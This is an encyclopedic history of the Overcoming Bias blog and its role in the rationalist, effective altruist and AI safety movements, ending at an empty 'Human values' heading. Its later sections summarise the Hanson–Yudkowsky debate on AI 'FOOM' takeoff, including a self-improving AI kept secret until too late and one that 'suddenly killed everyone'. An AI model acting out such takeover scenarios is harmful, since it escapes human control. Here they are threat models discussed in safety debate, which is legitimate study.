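# Overcoming Bias's influence on the rationalist, effective altruist and AI safety movements

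## The blog and how it became LessWrong

Overcoming Bias is a blog about why people believe and do what they do, and how they might do better. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, started it in November 2006 as a group blog on systematic errors in human thinking. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, wrote most of the posts. Early in 2009 Yudkowsky moved his essays to a new community site, LessWrong, and Overcoming Bias became mostly Hanson's blog.

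The rationalist community formed around LessWrong and related blogs. It overlaps with researchers who study the risks of advanced AI and with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Histories of these groups often mention Overcoming Bias near the beginning. The blog's own contribution is harder to determine, because part of the network existed before the first post and much of the growth came after Yudkowsky had left.

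### What existed before the first post

Yudkowsky had been writing about superhuman AI for ten years when the blog began. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to November 1996. The first message on the SL4 mailing list was sent on February 6, 2000. The list covered superintelligent AI, threats to human survival, and transhumanism, the project of radically improving human biology and lifespans. Yudkowsky's research nonprofit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, began in July 2000 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

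The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about the future of civilisation, with money from the IT entrepreneur James Martin. One of his earliest hires was Anders Sandberg. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Sandberg and Bostrom had both belonged to the Extropians, an online transhumanist community. MIRI and FHI therefore did not originate with Overcoming Bias, and some of the blog's contributors already had a meeting place online. The blog could still give both organisations readers, recruits and arguments.

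Hanson's field was prediction markets, in which people bet on an outcome and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. His university biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, credits him as a principal architect of the first such market inside a company, in 1990, and of the Policy Analysis Market that the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2001 to 2003. He also proposed "futarchy", a form of government where voters would choose the goals and betting markets would pick the policies most likely to reach them. Hanson therefore saw bias as partly a problem of institutions, since a good market corrects errors that no single trader notices.

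Yudkowsky came to the subject out of frustration with the reasoning of the people he argued with on SL4, according to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*. He tried to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, and failed. He then went largely quiet to work on AI safety, made less progress than he wanted, and decided to teach the reasoning skills the work required until there were enough people to carry it on. This account is a community's retrospective and may make the plan look tidier than it was. If it is broadly right, Yudkowsky had a reason to write the essays whether or not Hanson had offered him a blog.

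### A forum for selected authors

In the statement that opened Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that human minds tend toward overconfidence and wishful thinking and, worse, toward believing that they have already corrected for both. He proposed spending a bit less effort on each specific topic and a bit more on the general skill of being less biased. He listed several subjects to cover, including common patterns of self-deception, statistical methods, computational aids, and social institutions that discourage bias. A line on the site credited FHI with bringing it to readers, and at least some of them took it for the institute's own blog. One blogger who was working through the archive, nameandnature (2008), introduced it to friends as "the blog of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute". Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, also counts the launch as part of FHI's outreach.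 Hanson was a research associate there. However, Overcoming Bias' *About* states that none of the organisations listed as supporters paid anyone to blog.

The blog's first posts date from November 20, 2006, and one of the earliest saved copies of the site, cited in Rice's timeline, lists 21 contributors. Besides Hanson, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Sandberg, they included the economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz and the computer scientist David Pennock, all three of whom worked on prediction markets. The list also included the philosophers Michael Huemer, Guy Kahane and Rebecca Roache, the programmer Hal Finney, and Carl Shulman, who later wrote on AI risk with Bostrom. Three days after the first posts, a notice on another blog, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), identified Hanson, Bostrom, Finney, Peter McCluskey and Yudkowsky as transhumanists,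 a label that suits part of the group well but not the economists.

Prospective authors had to email Hanson a link to a thoughtful essay on the blog's topic, and the editors moderated posts. Hanson at first preferred the word "forum" to "blog". He explained in *Overcoming Bias dot com = Robin Hanson’s group blog on truth discovery*, a launch notice on a site about prediction markets, that in a forum the authors mainly talk to each other, while others are welcome to listen or comment. The editors soon found that expert talk alone would drive readers away. In an early instruction, *Contributors*, they asked authors to make half their posts accessible to a wide audience, to write about particular biases and hard cases as well as Bayesian theory, and to keep each post to at most a screenful of text.

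Anyone could comment. Under a later version of the rules, comments were supposed to be polite, on topic and under 500 words, and commenters were supposed to have no more than two of the ten most recent comments, or three on rare occasions. Readers could use a monthly open thread for longer contributions and general discussion.

The blog also reached some people outside this circle, including Andrew Gelman, a statistician and political scientist who posted there occasionally. Gelman (2009) found it fun but frustrating to write for people he probably disagreed with on 95% of issues, and felt that he was speaking a different language from most of them.

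### The Sequences

Yudkowsky posted every day from August 2007 until May 2009, mostly on Overcoming Bias. On a web page that he later updated, Yudkowsky (2008) says he began this as an experiment because he suspected that a daily deadline would make him write faster, and that it did. He wrote a very large number of short and medium-length essays on reasoning, probability, evolutionary psychology, physics and AI. Each linked to earlier essays for its premises, and they relied on one another so heavily that his page included a graph of the dependencies. He later grouped the essays by theme into "sequences", and most people now call the whole collection the Sequences. It has since appeared as a book.

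A few of the essays that LessWrong's *About Less Wrong* offers newcomers as samples give an idea of the method. "Making Beliefs Pay Rent" argues that a belief should tell its holder what to expect to observe, and that one which predicts nothing in particular is idle. "The Bottom Line" is about arguments composed after the conclusion: if a person has already decided what to write at the foot of the page, the reasons added above it do nothing to make the conclusion more likely to be true. "Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence" rests on an identity of probability theory. For a hypothesis H and a possible observation E,

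P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E).

Today's confidence in H is thus a weighted average of what it would be after seeing E and after not seeing E. If seeing E would raise it, not seeing E must lower it, though perhaps only slightly. Someone who treats both outcomes as support for the same theory has made an arithmetic mistake.

The mathematics was already known, and much of the psychology came from the academic literature on heuristics and biases. Yudkowsky's contribution was to assemble these into a single connected course, written in plain and often combative prose, that led from everyday errors to his views on AI. It was much longer than the screenful of text the editors had asked for.

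### From one site to two

By late 2008 the blog depended on Yudkowsky and Hanson, who both wanted to write less. On November 17 Yudkowsky told readers that Hanson planned to cut back after the two had debated AI self-improvement, and that he himself was behind schedule and would stop posting daily. Overcoming Bias was then getting over a quarter of a million pageviews a month. Yudkowsky described three options for its future. It could continue at a post a day if seven good authors each committed to one post a week. It could become a community site where anyone might post, readers voted, and editors moved the best contributions to a front page. Or the editors could close it to new posts and keep the archive online, which he thought better than a slow decline.

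Yudkowsky wanted to keep Overcoming Bias going with fewer posts of the same weight, advertise for new authors, and start a separate community site alongside it. "It feels premature," he wrote, "but I would like to try to launch an online rationalist community." As evidence that readers could supply good material, he cited the blog's most popular post to date, "My Favorite Liar", by an outside contributor, Kai Chang, about a professor who slipped one false statement into each lecture. Yudkowsky asked for software with voting, better threading of comments, and ways for people to find others nearby and meet. FHI and the Singularity Institute had both offered to pay for it if necessary. Both organisations were older than the blog, which suggests that influence did not run only from the blog to the institutions.

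Readers disagreed about the idea. Many said they would be happy with one Yudkowsky post a week, and several admitted that they could not keep up with the current pace. Sceptics expected an open site to end up like Digg, a link-sharing site whose quality they thought had collapsed as it grew. One of them called the blog the "Robin and Eliezer show" and doubted that it could survive without them. Others complained that questions from ordinary readers went unnoticed in the comments. One reader pointed out that the blog's readers already had an unofficial forum.

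On January 27, 2009, Yudkowsky announced a more definite plan. The new site, tentatively called Less Wrong, would run on Reddit's open-source code. Every new post would appear there, and readers would vote it up or down. The chief editors would promote the posts they approved of to Overcoming Bias, which would serve as the new site's front page. Promoted posts would move to the blog with their comments instead of appearing on both sites, because Google penalised duplicate text. Yudkowsky added that the editors might separate the two sites again if readers did not supply good posts.

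The two sites separated before anyone could test the arrangement. A trial version of LessWrong was running by February 26, when Yudkowsky noted that he, Hanson and Bostrom had revised some of their plans for how the sites would relate. On March 5 he opened the site to contributors. In *Posting now enabled on Less Wrong* (2009), he described only one connection between the sites, a pair of sidebars that each listed the other site's five latest posts. Promotion remained, but editors now picked posts for LessWrong's own front page. LessWrong kept the planned Reddit code, voting and threaded comments, and a wiki opened on March 12. Yudkowsky had also hoped to bring back commenting without an account, but LessWrong still requires contributors to register.

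The biggest change was that any user whose comments had earned 20 upvotes could now publish a post without asking an editor. In a progress report some weeks later, *Less Wrong* (2009), Yudkowsky counted 113 articles, 100 of them posted since March 5, and 12,428 comments, or about 110 per article. He admitted that the lack of automatic posting on Overcoming Bias had been "a much greater barrier to potential contributors than I realized." Among the new authors was Yvain, the pseudonym of Scott Alexander, who later started the widely read blog Slate Star Codex. Overcoming Bias had gathered the audience, but its rules had kept most of its readers from writing posts, so opening up authorship was LessWrong's contribution rather than the blog's.

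### What moved and what stayed

Yudkowsky's entire archive moved to LessWrong so that the new site would have something to read from the start. The old web addresses forward there, which can make Overcoming Bias's influence harder to trace. A reader who follows a link to one of his 2007 essays lands on LessWrong, which did not exist when he wrote the essay, and may well remember having read it there. Wolfers's four posts from the same year stayed on Overcoming Bias.

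Many readers moved to LessWrong with the archive, as did the habit of writing long, heavily linked essays, though some of LessWrong's first users also came from SL4. Hanson also wrote for LessWrong in its first weeks, and his "Rational Me or We?" was its second-highest-scoring post at the time of the progress report.

Hanson's main work stayed on the old blog. In a copy of its front page from the first week of March, Overcoming Bias (2009), he asks why voters prefer representatives to direct democracy, why investors choose actively managed funds that lose money on average, and why companies reject decision markets in favour of heroic managers. He answers each time that people want to associate with someone of high status and do not like to admit it. He calls the puzzle one of his highest priorities, because most of the institutions he has tried to design run into it. Other posts that week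 discussed a study of heart-care guidelines, in which a median of only 11% of recommendations rested on more than one randomised trial, and why the grocery chain Trader Joe's would list the sugar in its spinach pizza as "evaporated cane juice". Hanson also invited readers to a meetup at his home near Washington.

For the next three years Overcoming Bias was Hanson's wide-ranging personal blog. LessWrong grew, peaking between 2011 and 2013 at over 15,000 pageviews a day, about twice what Overcoming Bias had drawn in late 2008. In July 2011, more than two years after the split, founders filed the paperwork for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). CFAR is a nonprofit that grew out of the Singularity Institute and runs workshops on reasoning.

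In 2012 Hanson wanted time to write a book and took on three co-bloggers, Katja Grace, Rob Wiblin and Carl Shulman. Their careers show how close the blog remained to the effective altruist and AI safety movements. Grace went on to lead AI Impacts, which collects expert views on the future of AI. Wiblin became a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation that gives career advice. Shulman, who had been on the blog's early list of contributors, was a fellow of the Singularity Institute, as a reader pointed out under *Welcome Carl Shulman*, the post that introduced him. The same reader, who thought little of the choice, reported that Google's ranking of web pages gave Overcoming Bias a 7 and LessWrong a 6, so the older site had not become obscure when Yudkowsky left.

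Hanson found in 2013 that his working habits had changed, and the blog became his alone again. He now publishes it on Substack, where it has tens of thousands of subscribers. Reletter's directory entry for *Overcoming Bias* lists 4,691 issues and a pace of about two a week.

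## Surveys and personal accounts of who came through the blog

Many of the blog's readers moved to LessWrong, and the site's first survey gives some idea of who they were. *Survey Results* tallied answers from 166 people in the spring of 2009, when LessWrong had been open for two or three months. Respondents had spent an average of 13.6 months in the community, including their time on Overcoming Bias, so a typical respondent had arrived in early 2008, when Yudkowsky was posting on the blog every day. The average respondent had read about half of Overcoming Bias, and slightly more of Yudkowsky's posts than of Hanson's. The reading figures are rough because many people gave answers like "Oh, most of it", and the organiser scored "most" as 75%.

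The survey also covered the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence transforms the world. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to improve itself very quickly, while Hanson expected a change spread across the whole economy. Of the 114 respondents with an opinion, 85 (74.6%) preferred Yudkowsky's version and 29 (25.4%) preferred Hanson's. The other 52 took no side, so Yudkowsky's supporters were about half of the sample. The split probably overstates his support among readers of Overcoming Bias, because his supporters had followed him to a new site, while readers who preferred Hanson had less reason to leave the old one.

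By the next survey, in late 2011, LessWrong was much larger. *2011 Survey Results* covers 1,090 people, of whom 302 (27.7%) had been there since the Overcoming Bias days. Another 259 had come from other blogs, 121 through a friend, and 196 (18%) through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction that Yudkowsky began in 2010. *2012 Survey Results* drew 1,195 responses, with 265 people (22.4%) dating from Overcoming Bias and 262 (22.1%) coming through the Harry Potter fiction. The 302 people from Overcoming Bias in the 2011 survey outnumber everyone who answered the 2009 survey, so the first survey must have missed a good part of the audience that came over from the blog.

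| | 2009 | 2011 | 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respondents | 166 | 1,090 | 1,195 |
| There since Overcoming Bias | no figure | 27.7% | 22.4% |
| Came through the Harry Potter fiction | not yet written | 18% | 22.1% |
| Women | 3% | 8.4% | 10.1% |
| Libertarians | 45% | 32.3% | 30.3% |
| Liberals | 38.4% | 34.5% | 36% |
| Socialists | 12.3% | 26.6% | 27.5% |

The fall in the libertarian share is smaller than it looks, because the political percentages for 2009 leave out 28 people whose answers the organiser could not classify. Libertarians were 37% of everyone who responded that year. A reader who reanalysed the 2011 data found that long-standing members leaned more libertarian, and that this had little to do with how much of the Sequences they had read or how many upvotes they had earned. The reader guessed that these members shared the politics of Overcoming Bias, "a relatively libertarian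 blog", and that later arrivals included more people from outside America. Hanson's own political proposal kept a small following. In 2012, 29 people gave their politics as "futarchist", compared with 18 who called themselves moderates.

There is weak evidence that the essays changed people's minds. Yudkowsky argued at length on Overcoming Bias for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of reality. In all three surveys, people who had been in the community longer were more inclined to believe it. Knowing the physics seems to have made little difference. In 2012, people who could solve the Schrödinger equation, the central equation of quantum mechanics, gave many worlds an average probability of 54.3%, compared with 51.3% for those who could not. That difference could easily be due to chance.

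The pattern did not last for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, which was another favourite subject of the blog. Veterans were more likely than newcomers to believe in it in 2009, less likely in 2011, and no different in 2012. Even the many-worlds result could have arisen because readers who found Yudkowsky's physics unconvincing left.

The reanalysis of the 2011 data found that people with closer ties to the community expected the Singularity sooner. They were also more likely to name unfriendly AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with human interests, as the most likely catastrophe. But only 16.5% of all respondents chose it, slightly fewer than chose an engineered pandemic.

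All of these people chose to take part, and the surveys mostly reached those who were still reading the site. The organiser of the 2012 survey knew people who had built their lives around the community but had never taken the survey. One friend missed it because she spent her time in a chat channel, and another mostly went to meetups. The organiser estimated that only about 500 of that year's respondents had also taken the survey the year before. Anyone who read Overcoming Bias in 2007 and then lost interest, or took its ideas into another field, is missing. The phrase "since Overcoming Bias" also shows only when someone arrived, not why. Some of the veterans had already argued with Yudkowsky on SL4, so the blog did not recruit them.

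The link to Yudkowsky's writing is stronger among MIRI's larger donors. MIRI asked nearly everyone who gave more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first found it, and about 35 replied. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), 21 of them had found it through Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias or LessWrong, and four through his Harry Potter fiction. The count combines the two sites, so the blog's own share is unknown. It is also not weighted by donation size, and two people, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and the investor Peter Thiel, gave nearly half of that year's money.

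### Routes into AI safety

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the clearest case of someone who read the argument about AI risk on Overcoming Bias itself. When an interviewer asked him in 2018 which early arguments had persuaded him most, he named recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI could improve its own design and so become better at making further improvements. Tallinn knew the idea went back to I. J. Good in 1965, but he had read it on Overcoming Bias while Yudkowsky was writing there, and he remembered the argument as very clear. Yudkowsky's earlier writing was also online, so Tallinn might have come across the idea elsewhere.

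Tallinn then used his money and reputation to support the idea. Over about ten years he funded between 10 and 20 organisations and projects, usually starting with seed money and giving more if the people stayed and became productive. He gave MIRI $100,000 in its 2013 fundraising year, about 6% of the total. He also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. By Tallinn's account, Price had heard the arguments many times but began to take them seriously only when somebody with a practical reputation in software did.

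Nate Soares, who later led MIRI, read Overcoming Bias in its most active period but was not drawn in. In his 2013 introduction on LessWrong, written when he was 23, he said he had found Yudkowsky's quantum physics essays on the blog in 2008, read all that Yudkowsky had written so far, and moved on. Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fiction led him to LessWrong in 2010, but he only browsed. When he started the physics essays again on LessWrong in early 2012, they felt very familiar, and he worked out that the site had grown from the blog. He read the Sequences through after LessWrong kept turning up in his searches and he heard about new chapters of the fiction.

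Soares had spent years on plans for redesigning government, and the essays convinced him that he had overlooked a more urgent problem. In his longer account, *On saving the world*, he says he was wary of this conclusion because he had learned about AI risk from Yudkowsky and was biased toward his viewpoint. He spent months reading and reconsidering, and by July 2013 he agreed with MIRI. Yudkowsky had written some of the essays for Overcoming Bias, but Soares read them only because of LessWrong's archive, a novel's worth of fan fiction and some luck with search engines.

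The routes of some other early researchers are harder to establish. Carl Shulman wrote four short posts for Overcoming Bias in its first three months, on subjects such as expert consensus and textbook errors, according to Rice's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications*. In November 2008 he added two longer posts on what would happen if computers could run copies of human brains. His first papers on machine ethics date from 2009. Luke Muehlhauser said in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that the institute hired Shulman as a researcher around the end of summer 2011. The blog gave Shulman somewhere to publish before he had any papers on AI, but he was writing for it within a month of its launch, so he may well have been interested in AI already.

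Working with people at the Singularity Institute (SIAI) seems to have mattered more to Anna Salamon, who went on to lead CFAR, than any website. In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, Salamon (2009) invited readers to work with the institute. She wrote that working with this group had transformed her world and that "it felt like I was learning to think." Fifteen LessWrong users had spent the previous summer in a house in Santa Clara, California, working on projects to reduce existential risk. In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, one participant described five weeks of work on a forecasting project, the institute's conference website, and papers with Shulman and Nick Tarleton. LessWrong was only a few months old that summer, so several of the fifteen had probably read Overcoming Bias first, but they got their research projects through the institute's programme.

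Others were active on related mailing lists before the blog began. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* shows the cryptographer Wei Dai posting to the Extropians' mailing list from 1997 and to SL4 from 2002. In a comment under Wiblin's *I'm interviewing Carl Shulman* (2023), Dai listed the events that had probably made him the thinker he is, without mentioning Overcoming Bias. The events included emigrating from China at ten, an early career in cryptography, and earning enough to retire in his late twenties and do independent research.

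In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, another veteran of the two lists recalls that Yudkowsky's arguments on SL4 eventually convinced him that advanced AI was dangerous by default. He remembers that the community then went quiet, Yudkowsky stopped appearing in its chat channel, and the channel fell out of use. In his account, Overcoming Bias ended the lull by reviving the existing community rather than by converting strangers, and new people appeared once LessWrong opened.

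Some people took up AI safety without going through any part of this network. One researcher who had worked at OpenAI recalled starting in the field before reading *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject. The researcher knew about MIRI at the time but disliked its approach.

### CFAR

CFAR came out of LessWrong and the Singularity Institute's teaching. In 2011, the year of CFAR's founding paperwork, the institute held a short "minicamp" on rationality. Julia Galef, Anna Salamon, Michael Smith and Andrew Critch are usually listed as CFAR's founders. In 2012 CFAR was still growing inside the institute, and their expenses and donations that year are hard to separate. By 2013 CFAR had its own finances. MIRI reported that some donors who had supported it for its rationality work then switched to CFAR, as both organisations had planned.

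CFAR ran about 60 workshops between 2012 and early 2020. They drew on psychology and behavioural economics and were meant to improve people's everyday mental habits. Hanson had proposed something similar when he opened the blog, but he had no part in founding CFAR, and its staff and first supporters came from the circle around LessWrong and MIRI. Overcoming Bias contributed mainly through the Sequences and the readers who had come to LessWrong with them.

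CFAR's connection to AI safety became explicit in its funding and then in its mission. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Anna Salamon* (2016), the institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, recommended $111,757 for CFAR to teach "specialized rationality skills" to AI researchers. According to the project summary, even people with very high IQs have biases that are especially likely to distort their judgement about AI, and leaders in the field had found practice in overcoming those biases crucial to their progress. The summary is a case for funding, and its only evidence is the leaders' own impressions. In December 2016 Salamon announced that CFAR would concentrate on people working to reduce existential risk from AI, which brought its mission closer to Yudkowsky's stated purpose in writing the Sequences.

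### Effective altruism

Effective altruism had several beginnings, and most of them owed little to Overcoming Bias. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell in 2007 to find charities that could show good results for the money. On Felicifia, a web forum for utilitarians, people were comparing charities and causes by 2009. One member, Edward Miller, had already proposed judging causes by their "utility, attainability, and obscurity", four years before Karnofsky wrote about importance, tractability and neglectedness, the criteria that effective altruists now use. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who read Felicifia, launched Giving What We Can in 2009 with William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher. Its members pledge part of their income to effective charities.

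Ideas about charity also reached the rationalists. In early 2009 Salamon explained GiveWell to Yudkowsky in a comment on LessWrong. Shulman was writing for 80,000 Hours by November 2011 and briefly directed its careers research, several months before he became a co-blogger on Overcoming Bias. Effective altruism therefore influenced the blog as well as being influenced by it.

By Jonah Sinick's account, recommendations of the blog had little effect on him by themselves. His high school friend Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, introduced him to utilitarianism. Another friend, Brian Tomasik, pointed him to GiveWell in 2007, but its website had little content and he forgot about it. From 2008 several people recommended Overcoming Bias and later LessWrong, but Sinick was more interested in algebraic number theory. Amodei brought up GiveWell again in 2009, and this time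 Sinick followed it closely. In early 2010 Tomasik sent him some of Yvain's posts on LessWrong, which made sense to him because he had been reading GiveWell. He joined GiveWell as a research analyst in 2012.

Sinick thinks he would have become interested in effective altruism without meeting anyone from the movement, but doubts he would have acted on it. He gives GiveWell most of the credit. He also met many of the people he most admires through LessWrong, and says it is "genuinely unclear" whether he would have got to know them if Yudkowsky had not started the site. LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, so the blog may have indirectly helped him form those friendships.

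The blog's more distinctive contribution to effective altruism was AI risk. Karnofsky wrote in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) that he knew about the subject only from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and conversations with Michael Vassar, then the Singularity Institute's president. He was interested in the community partly because many of its members thought carefully about how to do as much good as possible. He believed AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that people were wrong to laugh the subject off, but he did not consider the institute a good place to donate.

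Karnofsky saw "an enormous gulf" between accepting that human extinction would be terrible and giving money to the charities that hoped to prevent it. None of the proposals he had heard seemed to have a meaningful chance of helping. It also bothered him that most of the arguments would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world or the people asking for money. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, replied in the comments that a lifetime of effective donations could plausibly reduce the risk of extinction by one in a billion, and that this would be worth paying for. Karnofsky answered that he would pay to avert a risk that small if he trusted the estimate, but that he had no basis for an estimate in this case.

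In January 2012 Karnofsky still held all three views. He later led Open Philanthropy, which became one of the largest funders of AI safety research. He had encountered the problem through the two blogs years earlier, but they had not persuaded him to fund the organisation working on it.

Julia Wise, who later worked on the effective altruism community, had a similar first reaction to AI risk. In *Messy personal stuff that affected my cause prioritization*, Wise (2022) recalls learning about it from reading a lot of LessWrong in the summer of 2011. She was already dedicated to global health, did not want another cause competing with it, and disliked the idea of spending money on AI.

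## How its arguments on AI takeoff, human values and rationality were taken up

The case for AI risk that Karnofsky and Wise found through the two blogs rested mainly on two claims by Yudkowsky: that a self-improving AI could quickly become overwhelmingly powerful, and that the result would be a disaster unless its designers had given it human values. Hanson disputed both claims on Overcoming Bias. He and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how to make people less biased, the blog's original subject.

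### The takeoff debate

Hanson began in November 2008 with an imaginary company called UberTool, in a series of posts that MIRI later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). UberTool plans to develop a set of tools that help improve one another, and to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

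Hanson's real-life comparison was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to the public in 1968. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone that computers could help people build better computer tools. He ran a skilled team on that principle for years, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson thought a few key insights had never been enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community of builders and users.

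Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. Evolution produces animals, but animals rarely change how evolution works. Scientists build on earlier science, but they do it with much the same brains as the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite its own design would also be improving the thing that does the improving. He compared this to pushing a wheelbarrow that goes faster the further it has already gone. If x is the AI's ability, a constant push gives

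dx/dt = c,

which is a straight line. The wheelbarrow gives

dx/dt = kx,

which is exponential growth. With stronger feedback, such as dx/dt = kx², x reaches infinity in a finite time. Yudkowsky expected a real AI to get nowhere below some threshold of ability and to "go FOOM" above it. He meant that within weeks or hours it would become far smarter than anything else around, and could soon produce technology that would take humans decades.

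Hanson thought there was a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and guessed that Yudkowsky put the chance at over 10%. But they both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact and risks would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly.

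Hanson objected mainly that the mathematics left too much out. If someone picks two things that speed each other up and ignores everything else, the equations will easily run to infinity. In a real economy, dozens of factors affect one another, some of them slow growth down, and the usual result is a steady exponential. He estimated that Yudkowsky's scenario needed an AI's capability to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week.

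Yudkowsky replied that the AI might take some years to reach the critical point but would then need only two to six orders of magnitude to develop nanotechnology. He saw no reason for returns to diminish near the human level, because human thinking has so many visible flaws. Correcting them might speed up the thinking part of science a thousandfold. Hanson answered that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. Hanson had the better of this exchange, since a list of flaws doesn't show how hard they are to fix.

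They also differed over how much time the rest of the world would have to react. Yudkowsky said his argument would still hold if takeoff lasted two years. Hanson pointed out that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could stay secret for that long.

### Fast growth without a single winner

Hanson expected very fast growth too. A few months before the debate he had set out his forecast in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), which divides human history into three economic eras:

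| Era | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up over the previous era |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |

Hanson wrote that if the next transition resembled the last two, the world economy would soon double every week to a month. His own ratios give slightly slower doubling times, since 15 years divided by 250 is about three weeks and divided by 60 is about three months. The economy doubled nine times in the hunting era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era, so the next transition might already be overdue. A comparison with the growth of animal brains, which doubled 16 times before humans appeared, suggested a date around 2075.

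Hanson thought the most likely cause was whole brain emulation, scanning a human brain in detail and running a model of it on a computer. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly on wages, so cheap copies of skilled workers would affect nearly every industry at once. But many firms would make and employ them. He argued that the gains from farming and industry were shared far more evenly than those from the origin of life, when one form seems to have eliminated all the others. He thought this was mainly because information had come to spread much more easily between competitors. Rivals copy what works, and they often share standards and suppliers.

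The forecast rests on very few cases. *Phase Transitions and AGI*, a later discussion on LessWrong, notes that even if the model is right, there is little information about the time between transitions. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky called arguments of this type "reference class tennis", because each side picks the set of past cases that suits it. A LessWrong reader had grouped belief in the Singularity with beliefs in a coming new world, none of which had come true, while Hanson had grouped the Singularity with farming and industry. Hanson gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before.

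### Later versions and a scorecard

The question soon reached academic philosophy. The argument in David Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) depends on whether a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers treated diminishing returns, Hanson's objection, as one way the argument could fail. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom, one of the blog's first contributors, gave a simple formula in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Yudkowsky expected the effort to rise sharply once the AI was supplying it, while Hanson expected the difficulty to rise as well.

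In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to judge takeoff speed from economic statistics. He defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A "slow" takeoff would still be faster than any growth in history, so the term covers Hanson's forecast as well as more cautious ones. Yudkowsky was willing to argue the point, but complained that the measure did not really capture his view, because he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone.

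In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn searched the original debate for predictions that could be tested against later events. The results slightly favoured Hanson.

| Question | Yudkowsky in the debate | Hanson in the debate | 1a3orn's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
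| Which comes first, AI or brain emulation? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, weakly |
| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do one project's improvements help its rivals? | Very little | Yes | Hanson |
| What matters most for progress? | Algorithms | Computing power and knowledge | Hanson |
| Does AI need humanity's accumulated knowledge? | Mostly not | Yes | Unclear |
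| How many insights are missing? | About ten, perhaps fewer | Many small ones | Leans to Hanson |

Computing power was the most important of these. Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996. The modern period of AI began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition program trained on graphics chips, which made a much larger network practical. Later progress needed far more computing power. AI companies also converged on one basic design, the transformer, so an improvement in language models often helps with images and speech too.

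The evidence is mixed on how much AI needs to learn from human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go in 2017 without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as support for his view. Hanson replied that he had always allowed for quick progress by narrow tools. Language models, which are much more general, learn from a large share of everything people have written.

Yudkowsky has said that GPT-3 was closer to his expectations than to Hanson's, because a simple design turned out to work across many subjects. 1a3orn searched their debate for a clear prediction of this and found none. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* thought its scoring attributed some predictions to Hanson that he would not have accepted. Hanson said during the debate that scoring a forecast requires a probability for each item and another person's forecast to compare it with. He and Yudkowsky gave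 very few probabilities, so 1a3orn had to infer most of their predictions from general arguments.

None of the seven questions directly tests what happens when AI does AI research, which is central to Yudkowsky's argument. Recent mathematical work makes a runaway look somewhat harder. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* finds that it is more difficult for ability to reach infinity in a finite time than recent economic models suggest. This can happen only if the time needed to go once around the feedback loop shrinks rapidly toward zero, though growth could still be faster than exponential without that.

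### Human values

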